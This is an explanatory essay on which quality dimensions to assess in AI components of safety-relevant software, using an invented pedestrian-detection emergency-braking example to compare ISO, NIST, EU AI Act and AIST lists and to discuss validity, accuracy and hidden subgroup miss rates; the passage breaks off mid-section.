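# Which qualities to assess in the AI components of safety-relevant software

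## What an AI component is and why ordinary software criteria do not settle its quality

An AI component is a part of a software system made up of a trained model, which determines the component's behaviour, and the code that prepares the model's inputs and outputs. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model gives the wanted answers on a collection of examples. Engineers use AI components for tasks where nobody has managed to write the rules by hand, such as image and speech recognition. The rest of the system consists of parts written as code in a programming language, which *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) calls programmed components.

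The surrounding code belongs in the definition because it can spoil a good model. If a programmer's mistake swaps two colour channels on the way in, a camera-based detector will miss people although its weights have not changed. Usage varies here. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) counts both the trained model and the whole AI system as "AI elements", and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the volume meant to fix the vocabulary, is still in preparation. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.)

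Safety-relevant software is software whose failure or poor performance can contribute to physical harm. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, counts only harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues objected to this narrower definition because a driver who trusts automated steering too much and stops watching the road is in danger even though nothing has malfunctioned. Learned components can also contribute to harm without malfunctioning. A detector that misses a pedestrian may have run exactly as its developers trained it, so the definition of safety-relevant software has to include poor performance as well as failure.

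An invented example, a car with automatic emergency braking, illustrates the remaining terms. A camera feeds images to a learned pedestrian detector, and when the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path, programmed code decides whether to brake. An encounter is one occasion on which a pedestrian is in the car's path and braking is needed. The detector may miss at most 1 encounter in 1,000, a limit the carmaker's engineers derived from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian. The example resembles published work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) for a machine-learning component in a pedestrian emergency braking system.

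A dimension is a quality on which people judge a component. Standards also call it a characteristic, attribute or property. A metric is a measured quantity that people use to judge a dimension, and evidence is whatever they can produce to support a claim, such as a test result with the records of how they got it. For example, the detector's ability to find the pedestrians for whom the car must brake is a dimension, and engineers can argue about its importance without measuring anything. The share of encounters missed is a metric for it. If the engineers replay 2,000 recorded encounters and the detector misses one, the metric is 0.5 per 1,000, half the limit.

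That number is weaker evidence than it looks. If encounters are independent, a detector that actually misses 2 in 1,000 would still have at most one miss in a test of 2,000 recordings about 9% of the time. And if all the recordings come from sunny afternoons in one city, the test provides little evidence about performance in rain. Engineers can also compare the share missed by day with the share missed at night to help assess robustness, the degree to which a component keeps its performance when conditions change in stated ways.

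### How engineers judge ordinary safety software

The car industry has a settled procedure for programmed software, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018) note in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that aviation, railways and nuclear power follow a similar one. Engineers begin with the hazards of the whole vehicle. They rate the risk of each hazard from A (lowest) to D (highest) and write a safety goal for it, which is a top-level requirement that the vehicle must meet. They then refine these goals in stages into requirements for individual pieces of software. The rating carries over to those requirements and determines how strict the work has to be.

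The design comes next, followed by the code. At each stage, reviewers check the new work against the previous stage, partly by reading code. Engineers call this verification. Testers then run the finished software against its requirements, first in small units and later in larger assemblies. The last product is the safety case, which lets a reader trace a piece of code back to the hazard that made it necessary.

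The braking code in the example suits this procedure well. Suppose it is specified to request full braking whenever the reported pedestrian is less than 1.5 seconds away at the current closing speed. A reviewer can check the comparison and the units, and a tester can try 1.49, 1.50 and 1.51 seconds. Because the code handles every value under the threshold the same way, a few tests can represent all of them.

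Salay and Czarnecki identify the underlying principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Measuring how often the software errs is secondary. This approach therefore depends heavily on the specification. If the safety requirements for the braking code are complete and correct, and the code meets them, then the requirements have already determined which safety qualities to assess.

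### Where the procedure fails for a learned detector

The difficulty starts with the specification. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) presents a classic formula from requirements engineering, D, S ⊨ R, which means that the assumptions about the environment (D) and the specification of the machine (S) must together guarantee the requirement (R). It also divides a goal much like the example's between two components. A perception component must always detect a crossing pedestrian, and a braking component must always brake if there is one. The braking requirement is fairly easy to turn into code. The perception requirement is hard to refine further, because somebody would have to define what a pedestrian looks like, and whether that includes a child on a scooter or a person bending down to pick up a bag. Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and others, suspected that such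 functions may be impossible to specify, even in principle. They cite psychological evidence that rules capture human categories only partly, and that people also need examples.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set is a finite set of examples that may not represent what the car will meet. Training is not verification either, because it can establish only that the model fits the examples it was trained on.

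Engineers can partly specify pedestrian detection. The high-level requirement, to identify the pedestrians the car must avoid harming, is abstract but complete, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. They can also add partial specifications. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest that if a pedestrian must be under 9 feet tall, developers can use that fact to filter out false detections. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) uses the term "semantic gap" for the missing link between the requirement in English and the raw pixels.

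For some tasks, researchers can work around the missing specification. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which replace it with a description built from data. The description is an over-approximation, meaning that it is wide enough to contain whatever the real perception module outputs over some part of the environment. Earlier work built such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove properties of the whole system, such as that the car stays within its lane. Contracts for pedestrian detection are probably harder to build, because a car's position in its lane is a physical quantity that engineers can measure independently, while the presence of a pedestrian in an image depends in the end on what people agree to call one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes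 a persistent "specification bottleneck", with safety requirements scattered over regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unwritten expectations.

Code review fails for a plainer reason. A reviewer who opens the detector finds weights, and no single weight means anything that she could approve or reject. Salay and Czarnecki tried to put a size on the damage. They took the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighted each one (1 for recommended, 2 for highly recommended), and computed the weighted share that a team could still use, averaged over the four risk levels:

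| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The pedestrian detector fits neither row because it lacks both things. The share of methods that still apply to it can be no larger than the smaller figure in each column, which is about a quarter for verification and half for testing. These shares depend on the two researchers' judgement of which methods apply. A partial specification would make some of the lost methods usable again.

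The older study by Salay and colleagues reaches a milder conclusion about the 34 techniques that the standard lists for single software units. About 40% did not apply to a learned component. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a model. The others applied directly or after some adaptation, and a few carried over surprisingly well. For example, engineers can inject faults into a neural network by randomly cutting links or changing weights. Salay and Czarnecki add that a person doing a walkthrough of a pedestrian classifier may spot bad logic without any specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian is. Ordinary criteria also still apply fully to the code around the model.

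The remaining option is testing, which samples from an open set of situations. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes real traffic scenarios as an open long-tail distribution, with a few common situations and many rare ones, in a world that keeps changing. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the conclusion that perception testing is in general incomplete because there is no full specification to test against.

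Ordinary programs also have far more possible inputs than anyone can try, but the tester of the braking code can generalise because the same line of code handles 1.3 seconds and 1.4 seconds. The detector has no such line, and a disturbance too faint for a person to notice can make an image-recognition model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Its tests therefore have to be statistical, like the replay of 2,000 encounters, and their value depends on how closely the sample resembles the road. Salay and colleagues caution that even a good estimate describes an average over infinitely many inputs, and that a particular car may do worse on the finite run of inputs it meets.

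### The four lacks of Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) is the fullest attempt in this early literature to compare these difficulties with a conventional list of software qualities. The three researchers, all at the car-parts maker Denso, looked for machine-learning counterparts to the ordinary steps of requirement, design and verification, and identified four gaps.

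The first problem is the lack of a requirements specification. Development teams commonly collect data and then split it into training and test sets. The two sets resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either matches real driving conditions. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that test data should serve as the requirements specification, so that a team decides its composition before collecting it. In their example, 40% of the data comes from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights, and each condition has its own required performance. The model must classify 90% of pedestrians correctly on fine days and 85% on fine nights.

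Second, neural networks lack a design specification, because engineers do not choose the weights, though they can design the training data and record the settings and random seeds so that others can repeat the training. Third, networks lack interpretability, since people can observe every activation and still not understand why a network gave its answer. Fourth, they lack robustness. The researchers suggest measuring robustness as the largest distance from a given data point within which the model still answers correctly.

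Of the four things lacking, only robustness and interpretability are qualities that a model can have more or less of, and someone could judge the pedestrian detector on them. The other two concern documents that ordinary engineers would have and machine-learning engineers do not.

Kuwajima and colleagues then examined SQuaRE, the ISO/IEC 25000 series, which is the conventional standard for the quality of systems and software. SQuaRE is a hierarchy: product quality includes reliability, reliability includes maturity, and one measure of maturity is the mean time between failures, which is calculated from two elements, the operating time and the number of failures. For each of the 366 elements at this lowest level, the researchers checked whether any of the four lacks would disrupt its measurement. They marked 20 of the 1,464 combinations as affected.

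SQuaRE measures functional correctness as 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number of functions considered. This measure is hard to apply to an AI component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking. B has no definite value, because pedestrians may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, and there is no clear way to decide whether detecting them all is one function or several. A is also indefinite, because a slight change in the image may turn a correct result into an incorrect one. Redundancy is hard to assess too. A second component ordinarily protects against the failure of the first, but two learned detectors may share an unknown weakness, in which case the number of detectors installed is a poor measure of that protection.

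Of the 20 combinations, 8 come from the missing requirements specification, 7 from the lack of robustness, 3 from interpretability, and 2 from the missing design specification.

The 20 affected elements are only about 1.4% of the 1,464, but that figure probably understates the effect on the conventional standard. It gives every element the same weight, and the affected ones are those a safety engineer would look at first: how many functions are incorrect, how many failures occurred, and how many serious failures the system avoided. The marks are also the judgement of three people, who do not report an independent check.

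More important, the method can only find old measures that stop working, so it misses qualities that were never on the old list. Kuwajima and colleagues recognized this and named the main omission, which is the quality of training and test data. Data quality in SQuaRE concerns data inside the finished product, such as a database of customers' addresses, but training and test data matter more for a learned component.

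They concluded that the industry needs widely accepted standards, possibly including a standard quality model, because society will not automatically accept each company's private practice. Five years later, ISO took a different approach in its specification for AI in road vehicles. It judged that it could not set detailed product characteristics because of the range of applications and the speed of technical change. It focused its guidance instead on the assurance argument that each project builds for itself.

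The invented detector's limit of 1 missed encounter in 1,000 covers only one dimension. A detector could meet it by reporting a pedestrian in every image, which would make the car brake constantly when nobody was there. Which other dimensions should people judge it on, and should the team that builds the car choose them, or a committee that writes one list for everybody?

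## What the published lists contain and how they differ

The carmaker's team could adopt an existing list of dimensions. Six of the published lists come from official bodies: two from ISO/IEC, one from ISO's committee for road vehicles, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one from the European Union's AI Act, and one from a Japanese research institute. They agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests, largely because they cover different things. Some describe a whole system or a learned component, and others set out what an organisation has to do.

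### A quality model for AI systems

ISO/IEC has extended SQuaRE, the software quality standard that Kuwajima and colleagues examined, to cover AI. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), which engineers usually cite by its number, 25059, keeps the conventional model of product quality and adds five entries:

- Functional adaptability is how well a system can learn from data, or from the results of its own earlier actions, and use what it learned in later predictions.
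- Robustness is how well a system keeps its functional correctness "under any circumstances".
- Transparency is how far appropriate information about the system reaches the people who have a stake in it.
- User controllability is how far a user can step in, appropriately and in time.
- Intervenability is how far an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm or a hazard.

The standard also amends functional correctness, which Kuwajima and colleagues had found problematic. It still defines this quality in terms of correct results with the needed precision, but a new note states that machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. ISO/IEC concludes that people must measure correctness and incorrectness carefully, and it leaves the choice of measures to other documents.

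Functional adaptability fits awkwardly on a list of qualities because, as ISO/IEC admits, more of it is not always better. A system that learns from its own uncertain decisions can reinforce them, making bad outcomes more likely. A safety engineer would probably prefer a pedestrian detector that does not adapt at all on the road. The other ISO/IEC document on the list, the 2024 technical report on functional safety (TR 5469), gives a reason for that preference. In its introduction, ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the model moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The same subcommittee prepared both documents.

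The second part of the model covers quality in use, meaning how the system serves people in practice. ISO/IEC lists transparency again in this part and adds an entry called societal and ethical risk mitigation. A note to that entry lists accountability, fairness, explainability, privacy, human control, labour practices and several other concerns, so a team could hardly give the entry a single score.

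The 2023 model leaves out safety as a product characteristic, traceability and data quality, all of which a safety engineer would look for. Data quality has its own model in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25012, which ISO/IEC is extending for AI in another series.

A draft second edition fills part of the gap. *Quality models for AI systems* (2025) is the copy of that draft from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. Its product model has 46 sub-characteristics in nine groups. Six are new for AI, one is amended, and 39 come unchanged from the general software standard. Safety is now one of the nine groups, with five entries: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. It was added because the general software standard gained a safety group in 2023, and it would apply equally to a program with no learned parts. Most of its entries also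 fit the car better than the detector. When the camera fails, for example, the braking system has to reach a safe state, but the detector alone has no such state.

The draft also includes traceability, but only in a new model for AI services, where it means that people can trace a service's outcomes to or from users' needs. That definition doesn't cover tracing a failure to detect a pedestrian back to the training data.

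### Two lists written for safety

Clause 8 of TR 5469 has the title "Properties and related risk factors of AI systems". Its headings are:

- level of automation and control
- degree of transparency and explainability
- issues related to environments, which include complexity, vague specifications, change, and learning from the environment
- resilience to adversarial and intentionally malicious inputs
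- AI hardware issues
- maturity of the technology

Several of these describe the component's surroundings or the whole field rather than the component itself, such as the complexity of a city street or the maturity of a technology. They affect how much risk a team takes on when it uses a learned detector, which is why a document about risk includes them. A team that used the headings to score its detector would be misreading them.

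ISO/IEC does not intend them as a fixed list either. According to clause 6.2, the properties that make safety-related systems dependable would ideally be generic, but data and specifications vary too much between applications, so "the properties are selected on a case-by-case basis". The selection starts from established safety standards, such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 26262 for cars, and clause 8 lists "typical" properties. The choice matters because the report classifies an AI technology partly by how well it satisfies the selected properties. The report does not specify who selects them or what would count as a bad selection.

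ISO made a similar choice for cars in its 2024 specification, ISO/PAS 8800. The specification describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a team can use when arguing that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, but it does not prescribe detailed product characteristics. The properties are a subset of the general ones in ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI concepts and terms, which lists robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness.

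ISO's PAS 8800 devotes two of its 172 pages to the annex on these properties and fourteen to an example of an assurance argument. A long chapter on data follows a dataset from its requirements through design, verification and maintenance. The properties therefore serve as material for an argument, and teams reach their requirements by a workflow that starts from the safety demands on the vehicle. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Kelly, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) takes several definitions from a draft of the specification, including representativeness (the data's distribution truly corresponds to the environment) and independence (for example, separate data for training and for validation).

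### Lists written for organisations and regulators

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the others. It wrote the framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI, so the characteristics describe systems in use, and much of the remaining text covers how the organisation manages risk.

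Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, covering risk management (9), data and data governance (10), technical documentation (11), record-keeping (12), transparency and information for users (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Only Article 15 reads like a list of qualities. The Act affects cars indirectly, because lawmakers must take these requirements into account when they write detailed rules under vehicle-approval law.

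*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Act's obligations are far from a specification for a component. It sorts them under eleven headings. Seven are the principles that an expert group advising the European Commission had published earlier, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. Under each heading, the paper lists ways to check compliance and marks each as a control (a check on procedures and documents) or a test (a trial of how the system behaves). It also marks whether the target is data, models, processes or the final product.

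They list seven checks for human oversight. All are controls and none targets the model, so a team can do excellent work on its detector without learning whether the team has met the oversight duty.

The Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline (often called the AIQM guideline), published by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), is the closest of the six to a list for components. The first edition, from 2020, distinguishes between external qualities, which the rest of the system needs from the learned part, and internal qualities, which the developers can inspect and improve. The external qualities are risk avoidance, AI performance and fairness. The eight internal qualities include the coverage and uniformity of the datasets and the correctness and stability of the trained model. AIST has revised the guideline several times since.

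The division between external and internal qualities suits the pedestrian detector. The braking system needs the detector to find pedestrians, which is an external quality. The developers work towards this by checking internal qualities, such as whether the training data contain enough people on rainy nights.

The table compares the six lists on the dimensions that recur in them. A dash means the list has no separate entry for the dimension. For PAS 8800, "general list" means the dimension is on the ISO/IEC 22989 list from which ISO drew its subset.

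| Dimension | ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | ISO/IEC TR 5469, clause 8 | ISO PAS 8800 | NIST framework | AI Act, Articles 9–15 | AIST guideline (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the list describes | Whole AI systems | AI technology in safety functions, and its surroundings | AI systems in cars, and their data | AI systems and the organisations that run them | Systems, data and the provider's processes | Learned components and their data |
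| Correctness | Functional correctness | Elsewhere in the report, under testing | Annex of performance metrics | Valid and reliable | Accuracy (15) | AI performance |
| Robustness | Yes | Environmental change; adversarial inputs | General list | Part of "valid and reliable" | Yes (15) | Stability of the model |
| Data quality | In separate standards | Elsewhere in the report, under testing | Own chapter | – | Yes (10) | Coverage and uniformity of datasets |
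| Safety | – | Purpose of the report | Purpose of the specification | Safe | Risk management (9) | Risk avoidance |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | General list | With accountability | Yes (13) | – |
| Explainability | In a note | With transparency | General list | With interpretability | Partly (13) | – |
| Traceability | – | – | – | – | Records and documents (11, 12) | – |
| Human control | User controllability; intervenability | Level of automation and control | General list | – | Human oversight (14) | – |
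| Fairness | In a note | – | General list | Yes | Checks for bias in data (10) | Yes |

Correctness and robustness are the only dimensions that appear, in some form, on all six lists. Only the AI Act lists traceability, which is surprising because ordinary safety procedure depends so much on tracing code back to a hazard. It may be missing from the standards because it is assumed to be part of good process.

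### One word, several meanings

The lists agree less on robustness than the table suggests. ISO/IEC 25059 describes it as maintaining correctness under any circumstances. Its examples include unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, external interference, and even attributes of proper operation as the developers intended it. That description covers almost anything that could go wrong with a detector. No team can demonstrate robustness in this sense, because no test covers every circumstance. NIST uses a milder phrase, "a variety of circumstances", which a team could satisfy with a modest number of conditions of its own choosing.

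In the AI Act, robustness mostly means that a system withstands errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. Article 15 allows a provider to achieve it with backups and fail-safe plans, and covers deliberately deceptive inputs under cybersecurity. The seven checks that Buscemi and colleagues propose under technical robustness and safety follow the same broad idea. They include stress tests, detection of data drift, fault injection, spare components, simulated attacks and handover to a human. Only one of the seven targets the model itself, by testing whether its confidence scores match its performance.

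Suppose the pedestrian detector misses far more people at night than by day, but the car also has a radar that triggers the brakes in most of those cases. Under the Act's meaning, engineers could reasonably call the car robust. The AIST guideline's notion of stability concerns how the trained model behaves on inputs outside its training data, so by that standard the detector has a problem that the radar does not fix. Kuwajima and colleagues used a still narrower meaning, how much an image can change before the model's answer does, and the detector might score well on that measure for daytime images. All three meanings are sensible, but a supplier's promise of a "robust" detector is ambiguous unless the supplier specifies which one applies.

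Transparency has the opposite difficulty, since the word has two meanings and 25059 uses both. The standard first defines it as the communication of appropriate information, such as a description of the training data, the test results and the limits of the system. A detector whose weights nobody understands can do well on this if its developers document it well. A few lines later, 25059 describes a system of low transparency as one whose internal workings are difficult to inspect from outside, and by that definition the same detector does badly. TR 5469 is closer to the second meaning. It calls a model transparent when people know and understand the scientific relationship behind the data, and it notes that teams often use AI where no such relationship is known.

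Kelly and colleagues avoid confusion over "transparency" by using two terms. "User transparency" is how clear the system's functions are to its intended user, and "interpretability" is how far people can analyse its inner workings.

### Extending the model to match the law

The split comes from a larger proposal by Kelly and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, to turn the AI Act's broad duties into properties that someone could check. They started from the 25059 model, found that it lacked several things a safety-critical product needs, and extended it. The main additions are safety and data quality as characteristics in their own right, along with attributes for human oversight, ethical integrity and fairness. For safety they recommend using industry-specific standards wherever these exist, which implies that a general model cannot settle the safety dimensions by itself.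 For cars, these standards are ISO 26262, ISO 21448 (on hazards that arise without a malfunction) and PAS 8800.

The researchers then assigned attributes to each article. Article 10, on data, has thirteen, including representativeness, completeness, consistency, temporality and traceability of the data. The article on human oversight has ten, the one on risk management has three (risk identification, testability and value alignment), and the one on technical documentation has only traceability. The researchers based these assignments on their own experience and reading, and the assignments do not measure how much of an article its attributes cover.

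The last step deals with supply chains, because a carmaker usually buys many of its components. Kelly and colleagues borrow the idea of a design contract, in which one party guarantees something on condition that certain assumptions hold. Their example is a component that recognises traffic signs, and the quality they follow through the chain is explainability:

1. The company that provides the component guarantees that appropriate documentation of its design, development and permitted uses is available.
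2. It can do this only on certain assumptions, for instance that people can analyse the component to understand its behaviour.
3. Each assumption becomes a technical requirement on somebody else. The developer of the model must supply explanations of how it treats each class of sign, and records of the training data and settings. The firm that integrates the system must specify the interface.

The method gives the parties requirements they can write into a contract, which the Act's text does not. But one of these requirements is for explanations that satisfy "the required level of explainability", and the level is not specified. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that precise metrics are lacking for fairness, transparency and adaptability, where a contract most needs them. They also point out that the meaning of human oversight is unclear in a self-driving car, and that faultlessness needs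 a new definition for components expected to make some errors. They do not claim to cover the Act completely.

Mapping a law to quality attributes identifies the qualities that the law mentions, which may not be the ones that prevent accidents. The example includes explainability because two articles of the Act call for it. A hazard analysis of traffic-sign recognition would more likely begin with misread speed limits, and it might not lead to explainability at all.

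### How good the evidence on quality models is

Many researchers besides Kelly and colleagues have found the standard model inadequate. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic mapping study, a structured search that sorts the literature into categories. Hamdani and colleagues searched five databases for work published between January 2020 and mid-January 2026 and found 3,628 records. Screening titles and removing duplicates left 224, reading the abstracts left 102, and reading the full texts left 20. Following citations backwards and forwards added 13, for a total of 33 studies.

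They sorted the 33 studies by the main difficulty each addressed. The largest group, with 13 studies, concerns the limits of existing quality models. Researchers in this group say that ISO/IEC 25059 has too few AI-specific entries, lacks metrics, thresholds and test methods, leaves gaps against the AI Act, and neglects some of the people a system affects. Six of the 13 studies extend an existing model, five build a new one, and two argue for rethinking the basic concepts.

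The proportion needs careful interpretation because the search terms included "quality model" and "quality attribute", which favours papers that discuss such models. Hamdani and colleagues also put each study in only one category, even if it fitted several. They left out studies that dealt only with data quality and kept to software engineering, which could easily exclude work by safety engineers on perception in cars. The figure of 13 therefore shows that dissatisfaction with the models is a common theme among software researchers, but not how often the models fail in practice.

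Hamdani and colleagues conclude that "early-stage and weakly validated research" dominates. Of the 33 studies, 19 rely mainly on conceptual analysis or on building a demonstration. Seven are case studies, which they note took place mostly in simulated settings, five are field studies, one is a laboratory experiment and one analyses literature. The 13 studies about quality models look no stronger, since about half are conceptual and only one is a field study.

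Nobody has yet shown, by comparing real projects, that teams using an extended model build safer components than teams using the plain one. The critics may be right that 25059 omits important qualities, but the evidence for their replacements is mostly that they look reasonable.

### Where the lists stand in October 2026

Nearly all of these documents are changing. The technical report on functional safety is to be succeeded by ISO/IEC TS 22440, which, unlike the report, is to contain requirements. The successor began as a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, which ISO/IEC deleted from its programme on 6 May 2024. On the same day ISO/IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, and the project now has three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*,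 the proposal for the guidance part published by the British standards body BSI, experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. Comments on the committee draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026, and further stages remain before publication.

*Artificial intelligence*, the notice for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, says Part 1 will set requirements for properties, risk factors and processes, to be used with existing safety standards. It does not say whether Part 1 will specify a set of properties or only require teams to choose a set and justify it.

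The new edition of 25059 is further along. ISO members finished voting on the draft on 12 March 2026, and CEN plans to publish it in Europe on 18 July 2027. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, is also in development. It is meant to supply measures for the standard's quality model, which would address one of the most common complaints in the mapping study.

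ISO's record in the Serbian national catalogue has listed PAS 8800, which covers road vehicles, as due for revision since 10 February 2026. It also lists two preliminary projects for a two-part successor as abandoned. ISO may not have given up on a successor, though, because its vocabulary volume on AI safety in road vehicles is still in preparation. The 2024 text remains the published version.

The European position is the least settled. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law once the European Commission has published a reference to that standard. In 2025, Buscemi and colleagues described the work on such standards for the AI Act as ongoing. DIN's *Quality models for AI systems* records that the committee responsible, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, is also handling the revised 25059. Adoption as a European standard does not by itself create the presumption.

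*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed providers' high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law.

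## Validity: whether the component does what the system needs

Of the six lists, only NIST's has an entry that uses the word "valid". The closest entries on the other lists, such as functional correctness, accuracy and AI performance, mostly concern how often a component gives the right answer. Validity also covers what counts as a right answer and whether anyone has tested for it properly. People use the word for three different conditions, and a component can meet any one of them without meeting the others.

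One condition is conformity, which means the component meets its written requirement. The pedestrian detector's requirement is to miss at most 1 encounter in 1,000.

Adequacy means that the requirement matches the real need. If the engineers wrote the requirement for "people on foot", a detector could meet it perfectly without ever reporting anyone in a wheelchair, and the fault would lie in the requirement. The number in the requirement could also be wrong, depending on how the engineers derived it from the hazard.

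The remaining condition is test validity, which means that the test measures what its users claim. If the people who labelled the recordings missed the same half-hidden pedestrians that the detector misses, the test counts those encounters as empty road and the miss rate comes out too low.

Test validity has a long history in psychology, where researchers measure things such as intelligence that nobody can observe directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl with formalising the central term, construct validity, and argues that it applies directly to AI. A construct is whatever a test is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides the evidence for construct validity into types that carry over to the detector fairly easily:

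- Content validity concerns coverage. The recordings should include children, wheelchair users and people at night, and not only the cases that are easy to film.
- Criterion validity concerns agreement with an outside standard. Detectors with low miss rates on recordings should also miss few people on the road.
- Convergent and discriminant evidence concerns other measures. The score should agree with related ones, such as results on a test track with dummies, and should not depend on irrelevant things, such as which firm labelled the images.

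*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that validity is judged for a particular claim, and that stronger claims need more evidence. Recordings from sunny afternoons in one city can support the claim that the detector finds pedestrians in those conditions, but not that it finds them in general.

AI researchers often skip the work of establishing validity. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a review by Bean and colleagues found that more than half of the benchmarks it covered had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. Slightly fewer than half came with no reported justification or evidence of construct validity. Those benchmarks test language models, often for vague abilities, whereas a test of pedestrian detection starts from a clearer idea of what to measure, even if nobody can fully specify it.

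### Accuracy, reliability and verification

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. If pedestrians appear in 1% of camera images, a detector that never reports a pedestrian is 99% accurate, but a car that relies on it will never brake for one.

Measures that avoid this trap can still leave out how much each error matters. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) works through one scene from a public set of driving recordings. The detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, so its precision (the share of its reports that were right) was 100% and its recall (the share of objects it found) was 56%. The proposed safety metric gives the scene a score of 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the car could have killed. That score is useful as a warning but too coarse for ranking detectors, because a detector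 that missed all nine objects could score no lower.

Reliability has two meanings, and neither guarantees validity. In measurement, a test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. A detector that misses the same wheelchair user in every replay gets the same score each time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can reproduce its score while systematically omitting part of what it claims to measure. In engineering, reliability means running without failure for a stated time, and a detector can do that for years while missing people.

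Verification checks work against its requirement, so it assesses only conformity. Borg and colleagues describe how ISO 21448, the car standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, separates verification from validation. In verification, engineers test whether the system meets its requirements in the hazardous scenarios they already know. In validation, they look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, estimate how likely the car is to meet one, and add any they find to the known ones. If nobody on the team has thought about a wheelchair user coming out from behind a parked van, validation might reveal the problem, but verification cannot.

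### What an average can hide

Suppose the carmaker replays 10,000 recorded encounters and the detector misses 50. The miss rate is 0.5%, five times the limit, and an engineer who sees only that figure might conclude that the detector needs to improve across the board. Splitting the encounters by type of pedestrian gives a different picture:

| Pedestrians | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
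| Wheelchair users | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 10 | 0.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

For most people the detector is almost exactly at the limit. Wheelchair users account for 2% of the encounters and 80% of the misses.

The overall miss rate is a weighted average, 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1%, so it depends on the mix of people in the recordings as well as on the detector. If only 20 of the 10,000 encounters involved wheelchair users, and the detector missed 4 of them and 5 of the other 9,980, the overall miss rate would be 0.09%. The detector would then meet the limit while still missing one wheelchair user in five. The recordings should reflect the mix of people on the road, but no mix makes the detector safe for wheelchair users. The requirement is inadequate unless it sets a separate limit for them.

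Real detectors have uneven miss rates too, though the published gaps concern posture and visibility more than wheelchairs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined several pedestrian detectors trained on CityPersons, a set of street images. Hiding any one joint raised the miss rate significantly. The detectors also missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, which matters because someone standing that way may be waiting at a crossing. More examples do not always help, since the detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, even though straight arms were three times as common in the data.

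### Counting frames or counting encounters

The simplest metric for a detector is the share of camera images (frames) in which it misses a pedestrian. But the car only needs enough detections early enough to stop, not one in every frame. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of road safety, scores whole encounters. A collision counts as avoided only if the system perceives the person in time for emergency braking at 7.72 m/s², which stops a car travelling at 50 km/h in about 12.5 metres. To avoid false alarms, the system must perceive the person in at least three consecutive frames.

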